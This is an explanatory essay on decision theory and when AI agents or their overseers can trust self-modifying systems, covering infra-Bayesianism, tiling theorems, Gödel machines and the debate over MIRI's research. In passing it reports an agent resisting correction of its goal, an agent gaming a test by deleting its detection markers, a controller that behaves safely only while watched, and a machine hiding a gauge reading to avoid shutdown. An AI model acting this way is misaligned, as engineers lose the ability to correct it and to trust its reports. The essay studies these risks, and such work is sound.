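Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism since 2020 for agents that are too small to describe their whole world. Where a Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability distribution, theirs gives a convex set of distributions. A hypothesis can thus describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility over the set:

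*the policy π that maximises the minimum of E(u | π) over all distributions in the set*

Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of a storm is between 0.1 and 0.4. Keeping the gate shut loses 40 units in a storm, so the expected loss could be as high as 16. Opening the gate always loses 10, so an agent that minimizes its worst expected loss opens it. When the agent learns something, its update rule also keeps track of what its policy would have earned if it had observed something else. Its later choices then fit the policy it chose at the start, so it can pay in counterfactual mugging.

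In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy ask how fast such an agent can learn. They define its regret as how far its reward falls short of the highest reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the correct hypothesis from the start. Their upper and lower bounds on this regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with total regret that grows no faster than a power of the number of rounds with an exponent below 1. The bounds do not account for the computation the agent needs to make its decisions.

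## When an agent has no reason to change its own decision rule

An agent that can edit its own code can evaluate replacing its decision rule the same way it evaluates any other action. Under some rules, the agent will then conclude that it should switch to a different rule.

### A causal decision theorist before Newcomb's problem

Suppose a causal decision theorist learns on Monday that the predictor in Newcomb's problem will study its code on Tuesday and offer it the two boxes on Wednesday. It knows that on Wednesday it will take both, because by then nothing it does can change what is in them. But on Monday it can still affect the contents, because its code on Tuesday will cause the prediction. It expects $11,000 if it leaves its code alone and $990,000 if it rewrites itself into an agent that takes only the opaque box, so by its own causal reasoning it should rewrite itself.

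The new agent will still take both boxes in some of these problems. If another predictor studied the old code on Sunday, nothing the agent does on Monday can change that prediction. So the best successor, by the causal calculation, takes both boxes from the Sunday predictor and one from the Tuesday predictor.

Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. Evidential decision theory has the same problem. Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, an evidential agent expects to gain $45 by committing to pay. Without that commitment, it will refuse once the coin lands heads, so it would rewrite itself first. The problem also arises in deterrence, a more familiar case. An agent may threaten to retaliate if a rival breaks a contract, but once the rival has broken it, retaliation only adds to the agent's losses. A rival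 who knows that the agent follows causal or evidential decision theory can ignore the threat, so the agent would like to bind itself in advance.

A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still defend taking both boxes. The causal rule makes it rational for the agent to rewrite itself on Monday, but that doesn't mean the rule gives bad advice to an agent that faces the boxes on Wednesday without having done so. The dispute over the bomb in the Left box had the same structure. Engineers have a more practical reason to care, because a machine that would replace its rule may soon stop behaving as they designed it to.

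### Agents that keep their goals

A machine might also rewrite its goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid this, because its current goal is more likely to be achieved if its later versions pursue it too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether an agent avoids this depends on how it evaluates the future.

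In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will have from the next step on. Suppose the machine at the dam gets a utility of 1 for each dry day and 0 for each day of flooding, and multiplies the value of each later day by a further 0.9. The most it can get is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Its present policy keeps the town dry on 95% of days, which is worth 9.5. It then finds a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1. If it ran the command, it would have no reason to prefer one gate movement to another, and the town would stay dry on only half of all days.

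Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which evaluate the command differently:

- A hedonistic agent values each future day by the utility function it will have by then. The rewrite is worth 10 to it, so it carries out the rewrite.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in control. Both options look worth 9.5, so it is indifferent and may rewrite itself by accident.
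- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts what its later self would really do. The first day is worth 0.95, and the later days are worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, which makes 5.45 in total. It leaves its utility function alone.

One theorem states that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so installing a policy that would choose badly after some observation would have a lower expected value than keeping the present one. An optimal agent would therefore not install it, and the same argument applies at each later step. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to reach the same decisions faster. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might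 behave badly in situations that never arise.

One example is a chess program that discovers a bug in the interface for submitting moves that lets it set its utility to 1. A realistic agent would not use the bug, but it might tamper with the program that reports who won, because this changes the information it receives without changing its utility function.

Designers may not want an agent to preserve its goal. If the engineers at the dam left the farmland downstream out of the utility function, a realistic machine would resist their attempt to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent meant to learn its utility function from experience may have reason to stop learning, and that one designed to explore even when this sacrifices some utility may have reason to stop exploring.

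The realistic agent also chooses without error and knows what each rewrite would make it do. Jakub Tětek and colleagues found in 2020 that self-modification can be harmful if the agent sometimes picks a worse action. One mistake can install a successor that makes more mistakes, and performance can then deteriorate exponentially. The theorem also does not satisfy the Vingean principle, because the agent evaluates each possible successor by working out its actions.

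### Effective policies

A set of properties is said to tile if an agent that has them never prefers to change them in its later self or successor. The term refers to how the properties then repeat over time, like tiles across a floor. Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which updateless decision theory (UDT) tiles. They describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

In the model, a policy pairs each observation with an action. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they also force the agent's response to some other observation. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, if a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, it can also convincingly pretend to do so.

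Any policy that contains rewrites has an effective policy without them. To find it, one replaces each self-modifying action with its twin and puts the forced response directly into the policy, until no rewrites are left. For example, a policy might be "on Monday, hold the water back and rewrite Friday's rule to 'open gate 3'; on Friday, keep gate 3 shut". Its effective policy is "on Monday, hold the water back and pretend to rewrite; on Friday, open gate 3". Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends with a single policy, which excludes endless loops of rewrites.

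Their first assumption about the world is policy fairness:

*If two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility.*

In a fair world, an agent's outcomes depend on what it does, not on how it arrives at its decisions. Punishing agents for walking east would be fair, because they can walk another way, but punishing them for being written in C++ would be unfair. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, since the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent takes. Every tiling theorem needs an assumption of this kind, because if someone paid a million dollars to any agent that deleted its decision rule, an agent that wanted money would delete it.

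The theorem for UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies from the prior, follows from policy fairness. Any policy that includes a rewrite has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which includes none. The agent could therefore do equally well by choosing the effective policy, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because the agent chooses its responses to all observations in a single calculation, so no decision has to rely on another. An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time while uncertain about the others, so it has other decisions to trust.

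### Trust between two decisions

UDT 1.0 sometimes prefers to rewrite itself. In the problem with the red and green buttons, it settled for $5 because it expected to press red in the other round. If it could press green and also rewrite itself to press green in the other round, it would do so, because it would then get $10.

A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. The simpler of the two theorems in the main text does this with an assumption called policy coordination:

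*If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions, judged singly, looks at least as good as the agent's own action.*

The button problem violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the best policy but pressing green looks worse in each round. Where the assumption holds, the proof starts from policy fairness, which implies that the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one. Policy coordination then implies that each action in the effective policy looks at least as good as the action the agent takes, and none of these actions is a rewrite. But the agent's trust in itself follows directly from the assumption that its decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

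In their third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. Suppose the machine sees a rain forecast on Monday and a high river on Friday. From its prior, it assigns these expected utilities to the four combinations of actions:

| | Friday: open gate 3 fully | Friday: open gate 3 halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: release water early | 80 | 70 |
| Monday: hold the water back | 60 | 50 |

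The theorem has five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* A rewrite forces exactly one action, in response to one other observation, and the forced action is not itself a rewrite.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* A rewrite is worth as much as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to take the forced action anyway. "Hold the water back and force myself to open halfway on Friday" is therefore worth 50.
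- *Faith in joint argmax.* "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. Suppose the machine takes the best Monday action and then, on Friday, does whatever belongs to the best combination. It must expect this to be worth at least as much as the best combination, here 80, even if it hasn't worked out which Friday action that is.
- *Action coordination.* The machine is certain that the Friday action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination. Suppose it is 90% likely to release water early, whatever it does on Friday. Opening fully is then worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 and opening halfway 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68, so opening fully is best by both standards.
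- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The machine is certain that on Friday it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends.

Now consider the rewrite "hold the water back and force myself to open halfway on Friday". The proof compares it with a series of alternatives, none of which is worse than the one before:

1. By fine-grained fairness, the rewrite is worth 50.
2. If the machine opens halfway on Friday, the best it can do on Monday is release water early, for a value of 70.
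3. If it can choose the Friday action as well, the best combination is worth 80.
4. By faith in joint argmax, releasing water early and then taking the Friday action from the best combination, whichever it is, is worth at least 80.
5. By action coordination, this is the Friday action that UDT 1.0 recommends. So releasing water early and then following UDT 1.0 is worth at least 80.
6. The machine is already certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, so mentioning this adds nothing. Simply releasing water early is worth at least 80.

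The rewrite is therefore no better than releasing water early without rewriting anything. The same argument applies to the best possible rewrite, "release water early and force myself to open fully", which is worth exactly 80 and can at best equal releasing water early without a rewrite. The machine needs to know that UDT 1.0 will choose Friday's action, but not which action it will choose, as the Vingean principle requires.

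### How much the assumptions already contain

Demski and colleagues point out that faith in joint argmax is a very strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

To see why, suppose the machine in the example has not finished its calculation for Friday. It assigns probability 0.9 to opening fully after an early release and 0.1 to opening halfway. Releasing water early is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79. Releasing water early and forcing itself to open fully is worth 80, so the machine prefers the rewrite. A coherent machine can value an early release at 80 only if it is certain that it would then open fully. More generally, a coherent agent that meets all five assumptions must already be certain that it will take the best later action, unless several are equally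 good. An agent that has not finished its calculations might be sure of the value of its later action without being sure which action it will take, but the theorem doesn't explain what would make it sure of the value.

To assume policy fairness is to assume most of the conclusion that UDT 1.1 has no reason to rewrite itself. If a rewrite matters only through the behaviour it produces, and the agent can choose that behaviour directly, a rewrite cannot help. But the conclusion also depends on the decision rule. Newcomb's problem is just as fair to a causal decision theorist, who still rewrites itself because it cannot otherwise rely on its Wednesday self to take one box. UDT 1.1 chooses Wednesday's action as part of its policy, so it has no such conflict.

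Fine-grained fairness can fail even when nobody is punishing the agent for how it thinks. Suppose a second dam runs a copy of the machine's program but had a different forecast on Monday. If the machine opens gate 3 on Friday after deliberating, the copy probably reaches the same conclusion about the same river. If the machine instead rewrote itself on Monday to force this action, opening the gate is much weaker evidence about what the copy will do, because the copy never saw the forecast that prompted the rewrite. The first dam's gate opens either way, but the expected utilities can differ. The theorem doesn't apply to such cases, so they don't refute it, but they are a realistic possibility for software, since copies of one program can run in many places.

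The limits on self-modification are severe too. A real change to a program would alter its response to many observations at once, and might not work as intended. Demski and colleagues think they can relax these limits considerably, but not completely for an agent that learns from experience, because it can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. They suggest handling these with the 2013 framework for self-referential probabilities, but that framework is not computable.

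### Tiling for agents that learn

A logical inductor learns how reliable its own estimates are, so it might acquire through experience some of the trust that the third theorem assumes. Sam Eisenstat has a restricted result of this kind, but the only proof is informal and unrefereed.

Eisenstat's agent chooses between two actions each day. Its utility is a computable function of the whole infinite sequence of its actions, in which later actions matter less and less. Each day it uses a logical inductor to estimate the value of each action, assuming that it will choose all the later ones itself. The agent could instead follow a fixed, efficiently computable schedule of actions for the next k days and then go back to making its own choices. According to Eisenstat's result, for any fixed k, the expected gain from doing so eventually becomes negative or approaches zero, even relative to the shrinking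 amount still at stake.

This trust is limited, because the agent learns to prefer its own judgement only to that of procedures it can fully predict. The proof requires the agent to know each of B's actions in advance, so the schedule cannot react to the river or depend on the inductor's future prices. The proof also assumes that the agent's estimate for "whatever I do today" comes to match its estimate for the specific action it finds best, even if B had chosen its last k actions. This is a substantial assumption, because logical inductors tend to be accurate about what they usually do but inaccurate about what they never do. Because the agent can calculate what the other action would have earned, it learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

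*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an unrefereed forum post, considers agents that choose both an action and the program that will run next. It requires an agent's estimate for "whatever I do" to equal its estimate for the action it takes. A causal agent fails this requirement when it plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor. It keeps seeing that the side it did not choose would have won, and eventually expects ½ from heads and ½ from tails. But it expects 0 from "whatever I do", because it always loses.

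The post also assumes that the agent can work out the next move of any program it might switch to. Suppose a fair environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers, and another program can perform it correctly. The agent has a reason to become that program unless it can compute the program's next step, in which case it can copy the step and keep its own decision rule. But a slower machine cannot compute a faster successor's next move in time to copy it, so this argument doesn't apply to the hand-over at the dam.

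The proof fails if the agent explores at random, but without exploration the agent's estimates for actions it never takes may be worthless. The proof also relies on a form of trust in later estimates that, according to the post, does not hold in general. In the discussion, the post's author became less confident that the special case the proof needs holds.

Demski's *Communication & Trust* (2025) relaxes a different assumption, made in *Understanding Trust*, that self-modifying actions are a separate class, have known effects and always succeed. Instead, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. At the dam, for example, opening gate 3 might flood the room that houses the machine's computer. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

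*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, another unrefereed sketch, tries to do without the implausible certainty in the third theorem. It lets the value in step 4 fall short of the best combination by an amount ε. This shortfall does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent never prefers a rewrite by more than ε. In the example with unfinished calculations, early release was worth 79 instead of 80, and the machine preferred the rewrite by exactly 1.

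The sketch then gives an argument, based on bounded inductive agents, that the average shortfall approaches zero over many rounds. These agents learn by auction from the rewards they receive. The sketch gives similar arguments for the errors in steps 5 and 6. But a small average is weak protection if a single rewrite can do lasting damage. Suppose the machine prefers a rewrite by one unit on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and has no preference on other days. By day 1,000 its average preference is only 0.01, although it has had a reason to rewrite itself on ten days.

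The sketch needs further conditions. One version of the result assumes that the agent's choice after one observation is probabilistically independent of its choice after the other, and that one of its actions is best whatever it does elsewhere. Another version drops these conditions but requires the agent to try every combination of actions infinitely often, at an ever lower rate. A town might accept this for routine releases of water, but not during floods. Both versions limit a rewrite to a single response and assume that the modified agent uses the same inductor. The sketch leaves open what happens when a successor has its own.

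That open case is closer to the problem of a person relying on an AI system. In his mentor profile for the research training programme MATS, *Abram Demski*, Demski writes that he has made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. He now wants to model when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress by AI.

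### Rewriting after a proof or after a test

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, has a much stricter condition for self-modification than any of these agents. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs, using axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its utility function and what its designers know about the environment. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. Since continuing might turn up a better rewrite, the proof already accounts for the value of waiting. In this sense each rewrite is optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

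The machine does not make a change, even a good one, unless it can prove that the change is an improvement. It also faces the Löbian obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on whether the new version's proofs are reliable. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement.

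Even a proof of improvement can mislead if it concerns the wrong quantity. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies agents that change themselves exactly when they can prove an immediate gain in utility, and describes a tension between this criterion and the conditions for learning reliably from limited data. For example, a dam controller might add enough adjustable parameters to fit every flood on record. This would immediately improve its score on those floods but could make it worse at predicting the next one.

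The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI presented in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It is a coding agent built around a fixed language model. Only the surrounding code changes, such as the agent's tools and the instructions it gives the model. The system repeats this cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
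2. That agent examines a record of its failures and edits its own code.
3. The system tests the new version on a coding benchmark.
4. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helps because some of them have better descendants.

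These gains show that self-modification can work without proofs, at least where a test can measure success and a failed version does no harm. They are not evidence that an agent will leave its safeguards alone. In a separate experiment, the developers rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims.

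Zhang and colleagues describe two later systems that change what the test measures. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do, rather than using the agent's own score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents in a series of limited periods, so that the standard doesn't shift constantly. Neither requires a proof that a rewrite is beneficial.

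Passing a test once also implies little about later rewrites. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two systems with the same language model, initial agent and first update. The update passes validation and raises the expected reward in both. One system can then improve further, but in the other every later modification leaves the reward unchanged, and no measurement of the first step could distinguish them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, engineers must recheck any safety guarantee established for the old mechanism.

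Choosing a better benchmark may not be enough either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers agents that accept a change only after verifying it. It constructs cases, using a program's ability to refer to its own code, in which performance on the real objective falls even though the agent never modifies its goal. No improvement to the proxy score prevents this, but bounding the evaluation and allowing only finitely many proposals does. At the dam, the engineers could let the machine choose among twenty versions of its code after running each through the same fixed set of simulated floods. They would give up open-ended self-improvement, and the quality of the choice would still depend on how well the simulations represent real floods.

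## From a theorem about ideal agents to a judgement about a real reasoner

The engineers at the dam now have several theorems about ideal agents, and one real program that may take over the gates. None of the theorems mentions the program. To apply one to it, they need an argument with four premises:

1. *Theorem.* Any agent that meets conditions A has property T.
2. *Fit.* This reasoner meets A closely enough.
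3. *Robustness.* T survives small departures from A.
4. *Sufficiency.* T is enough for the kind of trust in question.

"Closely enough" and "small" must refer to the same threshold. If the program's probabilities are within 0.05 of coherent ones but T holds only for departures of up to 0.01, the argument fails, even though each premise may sound true by itself.

Demski holds that a proposed AI safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety. He adds that nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions, but that researchers can keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously.

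### Applying the argument to three results

Garrabrant and colleagues proved the theorem on self-trust for every market that meets their criterion for logical inductors. Establishing whether the program meets that criterion is harder, because the criterion concerns an infinite sequence of prices. No finite record of the program's forecasts could show whether it does, so the engineers would have to work from its code.

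The self-trust theorem still applies to a program that prices badly on only finitely many days. But a program that forever priced distant digits of π one cent too low would not be a logical inductor, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Someone would have to prove separately that a reasoner whose prices are always nearly right can nearly trust itself. Even when the theorem applies, it isn't enough for the engineers to decide whether to rely on the program by next winter, because it is about the program's confidence in its own later opinions. The theorem on calibration is more relevant to that decision, but it also holds only in the limit.

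Total trust comes closer to what the engineers need, since it means they would rather let the program decide. They can check for it by calculation if they have a table of the probabilities the program would hold in each situation, but for a real program that table could be enormous.

Total trust is also fragile. In the river example, a shift of one sixteenth within one row ruled it out, though the resulting mistake meant losing only 1 unit a third of the time. With stakes 300 times as high, the same shift would lead to an average loss of 100 units. The theorem also describes the hand-over as the trustor sees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust well-grounded only if the trustee is in fact trustworthy, which here requires the table to be accurate.

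Of the three, the tiling theorems are the weakest at the start of the argument, because their assumptions contain so much of the conclusion. Demski and colleagues give an alternative version of their third theorem, which assumes that learning what the agent does on one occasion never changes which action is best on another. In the example with the rain forecast, opening gate 3 fully on Friday was best whatever the machine did on Monday. If holding the water back and then opening halfway were worth 65 instead of 50, the best action on Friday would depend on Monday's, and the assumption would fail. The version in their main text, which they consider better, would still apply.

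Both versions require the machine to be certain that it will follow its decision rule. Suppose it is only 99% sure, and would lose 1,000 units if it lapsed. Its expected loss is 10 units, so it would give up 9 units for a rewrite that prevents the lapse. A small departure from certainty is harmless only if the stakes are limited. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project proposal, Demski says he wants this research to check, among other things, what happens when the assumptions are not precisely true.

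### A coherent controller and a competent one

Two imaginary controllers show why sufficiency is a separate premise.

The engineers copied the desert controller's starting beliefs from a dam in a desert, where a storm comes one day in a thousand, but at this dam a storm comes one day in five. When the barometer falls, the controller updates by Bayes' rule and gives a storm a probability of 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999), or about 0.009. It expects to lose about 0.4 units by keeping the gate shut and 10 by opening it, so it keeps the gate shut. It would open the gate only after three independent signs as strong as a falling barometer. The real chance of a storm is 69%, so the real expected loss from keeping the gate shut is about 28. Yet no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against this controller.

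The revenue controller has accurate beliefs and gives a storm a probability of 0.69. Its goal is to earn money from electricity. Opening the gate wastes 10 units' worth of water, and a flood would cost the town 40 units but the power company nothing. So the controller keeps the gate shut, and it has made no mistake in its reasoning.

Coherence, Bayesian updating and van Fraassen's Reflection do not exclude the desert controller, because they only relate its probabilities to one another. Total trust does not exclude it either, since an engineer with the same false belief about storms could totally trust it. The tiling theorems take the agent's prior as given, so they do not exclude a controller whose prior is wrong. The results about learning, for logical inductors and bounded inductive agents, could exclude it, but they hold only in the long run.

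The results about belief alone do not exclude the revenue controller. Dorst and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the expert uses the trustor's utilities, and Herrmann and colleagues' theorem does count against letting it make every decision. Tiling makes the problem worse, because a controller that pursues revenue and has no reason to change itself will go on pursuing revenue. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* aims in this part of the work for an architecture that "can at least be aligned with some end goal", and choosing the right goal is a further problem.

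An opposed reasoner also makes evidence harder to interpret. Demski points out that intelligent agents can break patterns that would otherwise be robust, often deliberately. A thousand safe releases by an honest controller are good evidence that the next will be safe, but the same record from the revenue controller might show only that it knew the engineers were watching.

### What supporters expect from the theory

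Demski and colleagues want theorems about trust to serve people as well as machines. Results about an AI system trusting its successor would help to preserve a safety property that engineers have already chosen. Results about a human trusting an AI system would help engineers decide which properties to choose. An AI system that trusts humans would be corrigible, meaning that it would not try to encourage, prevent or manipulate a decision to modify it or shut it down. If the machine at the dam hides a gauge reading so that an engineer will leave it switched on, it does not trust her in this sense.

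Demski adds that tiling matters even if nobody plans to let a system rewrite itself. If the system would remove its safeguards given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it and must make sure it never gets that chance. He concedes that the theorems are still far from yielding practical advice. He thinks work on logical uncertainty could succeed completely without showing when humans can trust AI, because it mainly concerns AI systems whose values are fixed. He therefore wants to extend the theory to people who are unsure of their own values, groups who disagree, and parties who describe the world in different terms.

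Researchers have called MIRI's wider programme "highly reliable agent designs". Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that people defend it for four different reasons:

- *Incidental utility.* The work is of some use, for example in understanding how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail.
- *Deconfusion.* Researchers cannot make advanced AI safe while they are so confused about what agents are and how they should reason.
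- *Precise specification.* A sufficiently exact theory would let engineers build at least one advanced system that they understand.
- *Prediction.* A still more powerful theory would let them predict roughly what any advanced system will do, however its developers built it.

Precise specification would make the theory fit the system by construction, and prediction would let engineers assess a program someone else had trained. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did. MIRI researchers usually defended the work as deconfusion. Supporters of this view compare building advanced AI today with trying to fly to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. Rice and Manheim quote Demski, who does not think there is a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". He works on the subject because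 he is still confused about it, and AI safety seems fairly hopeless to him while that confusion lasts.

This defence is easier to accept than the others. The problem of the $5 and $10 bills exposed an error in a natural way of reasoning about actions one does not take, which is worth knowing even if nobody ever builds an agent that searches for proofs. But someone who offers only this defence does not claim that the theory fits any real reasoner. The theory may help the engineers ask better questions about the program, but they cannot use it to judge the program.

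### The dispute over relevance

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the name "realism about rationality" to an outlook he doubted. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Ngo thought intelligence was more like an organism's evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't reduce to a simple formula because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. If he was right, no tidy set of conditions A may fit a real reasoner well.

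Demski replied that he too thought rationality was more like fitness, but that biologists still need the theory of evolution. The disagreement then turned to what one can build on an imprecise theory. Rice and Manheim report that Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support two or more further levels of reasoning. A judgement about the program at the dam needs several such levels, from the theorem to the code and from the code to its behaviour in a flood. Shah's objection is therefore stronger against a formal verdict than against deconfusion. Ngo has since moved close to the view he criticised, but that alone does not answer the comparison with fitness.

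Daniel Dewey, who led the funder Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, put numbers on his doubts. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he imagined that the programme had reached maturity while others did little alignment research. He gave a probability of about 20% that it would then significantly help researchers build aligned systems. Allowing for other research reduced this to about 10%. He gave three main reasons:

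- He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone to predict, explain or repair a fault in a real AI system.
- Few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own technical advisers, to review MIRI's papers, and their reviews were mostly unfavourable.
- It seemed more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed.

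Dewey himself qualified the evidence from the reviews. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up, so a lack of supporters can be misleading. He also favoured funding some of the work because other funders were likely to neglect it.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he did not expect anyone to prove an advanced system safe before running it. He worried about small early choices with lasting effects. For example, the designers of the C programming language chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security flaws decades later. He argued that basic theory shows engineers which tools suit a problem, as the work of Bayes, Turing and Claude Shannon has done. Another commenter suspected that training on human reasoning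 looked better only because fewer people had criticised it.

Today's most capable systems are language models that learn from human writing. This supports Dewey's doubt that MIRI's formalisms would describe the first advanced systems. But it does not show that his preferred approach works, since a model trained on human text may reach its conclusions by steps that people would not endorse.

### Whether coming closer to an ideal helps

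No real reasoner is perfectly coherent, so the argument depends on whether approximate coherence is worth having. Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that it is. She and Glauber De Bona had shown that a reasoner can approach coherence in a way that both improves accuracy, whatever the truth turns out to be, and reduces the loss that a Dutch book can guarantee.

Suppose the machine gives "storm" a probability of 0.5 and "no storm" a probability of 0.7. The closest coherent pair is 0.4 and 0.6. If we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors, moving to this pair reduces inaccuracy from 0.74 to 0.72 if a storm comes and from 0.34 to 0.32 if it doesn't. Moving only halfway, to 0.45 and 0.65, also reduces inaccuracy in both cases, and it halves the bookmaker's guaranteed profit from 20 cents to 10. But moving to a different coherent pair can increase inaccuracy. Moving to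 0.3 and 0.7, for example, raises it to 0.98 if a storm comes.

The benefit is less certain when an ideal has several separate conditions. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome cannot hold, satisfying more of the others may make things worse. This problem of the second best can arise for reasoners as well as economies.

Suppose the gates are under repair, so the only available precaution is to evacuate the streets by the river. Evacuating costs 30 units, and staying costs 40 if there is a storm, so evacuating is worthwhile only if the probability of a storm is above 0.75. The machine departs from the ideal in two ways:

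- It receives two barometer readings. Its wiring diagram implies that both come from the same barometer, but the machine has not worked this out and treats them as independent evidence.
- It reacts too weakly to each reading. Under Bayes' rule, a falling barometer multiplies the odds of a storm by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, but the machine multiplies them by only 3.

The odds of a storm start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. When both readings fall, the machine multiplies the odds by 3 twice and gets 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. This happens to be correct. The machine does not evacuate, and the expected loss is about 27.7.

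The engineers now make the machine update by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds by 9 twice, arrives at a probability of 0.95, and evacuates at a cost of 30. It meets one more condition of ideal reasoning and does worse. It would get the right answer again if it also worked out what the wiring diagram implies, but no real machine can work out everything that follows from its information. The engineers therefore cannot measure fit by counting the conditions a program meets, and need to know how its remaining errors interact.

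David Christensen raised a different difficulty in 2007. He argued that evidence of one's own fallibility can make it impossible to satisfy every ideal of reasoning at once. Suppose the machine correctly calculates that gate 3 can bear a certain load. A technician then reports that machines of this type have a memory fault that causes an error in one calculation in five. A logically omniscient reasoner must remain certain of the result, because it follows from the axioms. But a reasoner that takes the report seriously should become less confident, even though it has made no mistake.

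The engineers would surely prefer a machine that reports the doubt, even though that machine is further from logical omniscience. A logical inductor only partly solves the problem. It can be uncertain about a calculation it has not finished, but it treats everything its deductive process outputs as true, so its definition does not allow for evidence that the process is faulty.

Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends the study of ideal rationality, which it distinguishes from the study of norms that most people can satisfy most of the time. Ideal epistemology is about what rationality requires when we set human limits aside, so the fact that nobody can meet those requirements is no objection to it. This is a good defence of the theorems, but it doesn't address fit or robustness, which need a theory of reasoners with limits.

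### Judging with one's own unproven reasoning

Whoever assesses the program must also rely on their own reasoning, which they have not proved sound. In 1986 the philosopher William Alston used the term "epistemically circular" for arguments that rely on a source of belief to support the claim that the same source is reliable. For example, someone might conclude that her eyesight is good by recalling many times when she saw something and it was there. Her conclusion is not one of her premises, so the argument is not circular in the ordinary sense. But someone could defend a crystal ball with the same kind of argument, by consulting it about its own record.

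The engineers are in a similar position when they use arithmetic to check a proof about a machine that does arithmetic. A proof that their own reasoning is sound would be poor evidence, as it is for any proof system. Informal judgement has the same problem, because people who rely on experience or reputation also use reasoning they have not proved sound. So circularity is no more an objection to formal assessment than to informal judgement, although it does mean that formal assessment cannot replace trust altogether.

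Having several reviewers check a proof or program helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses a serious flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, two reviewers both miss it 1% of the time. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all the reviewers share, two reviewers both miss it about 5.3% of the time, and adding more reviewers can't reduce this below 5%. Reviewers who learned from the same textbooks may share such a blind spot, as may AI reviewers trained on the same data as the program.

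### Competence, audit and institutions

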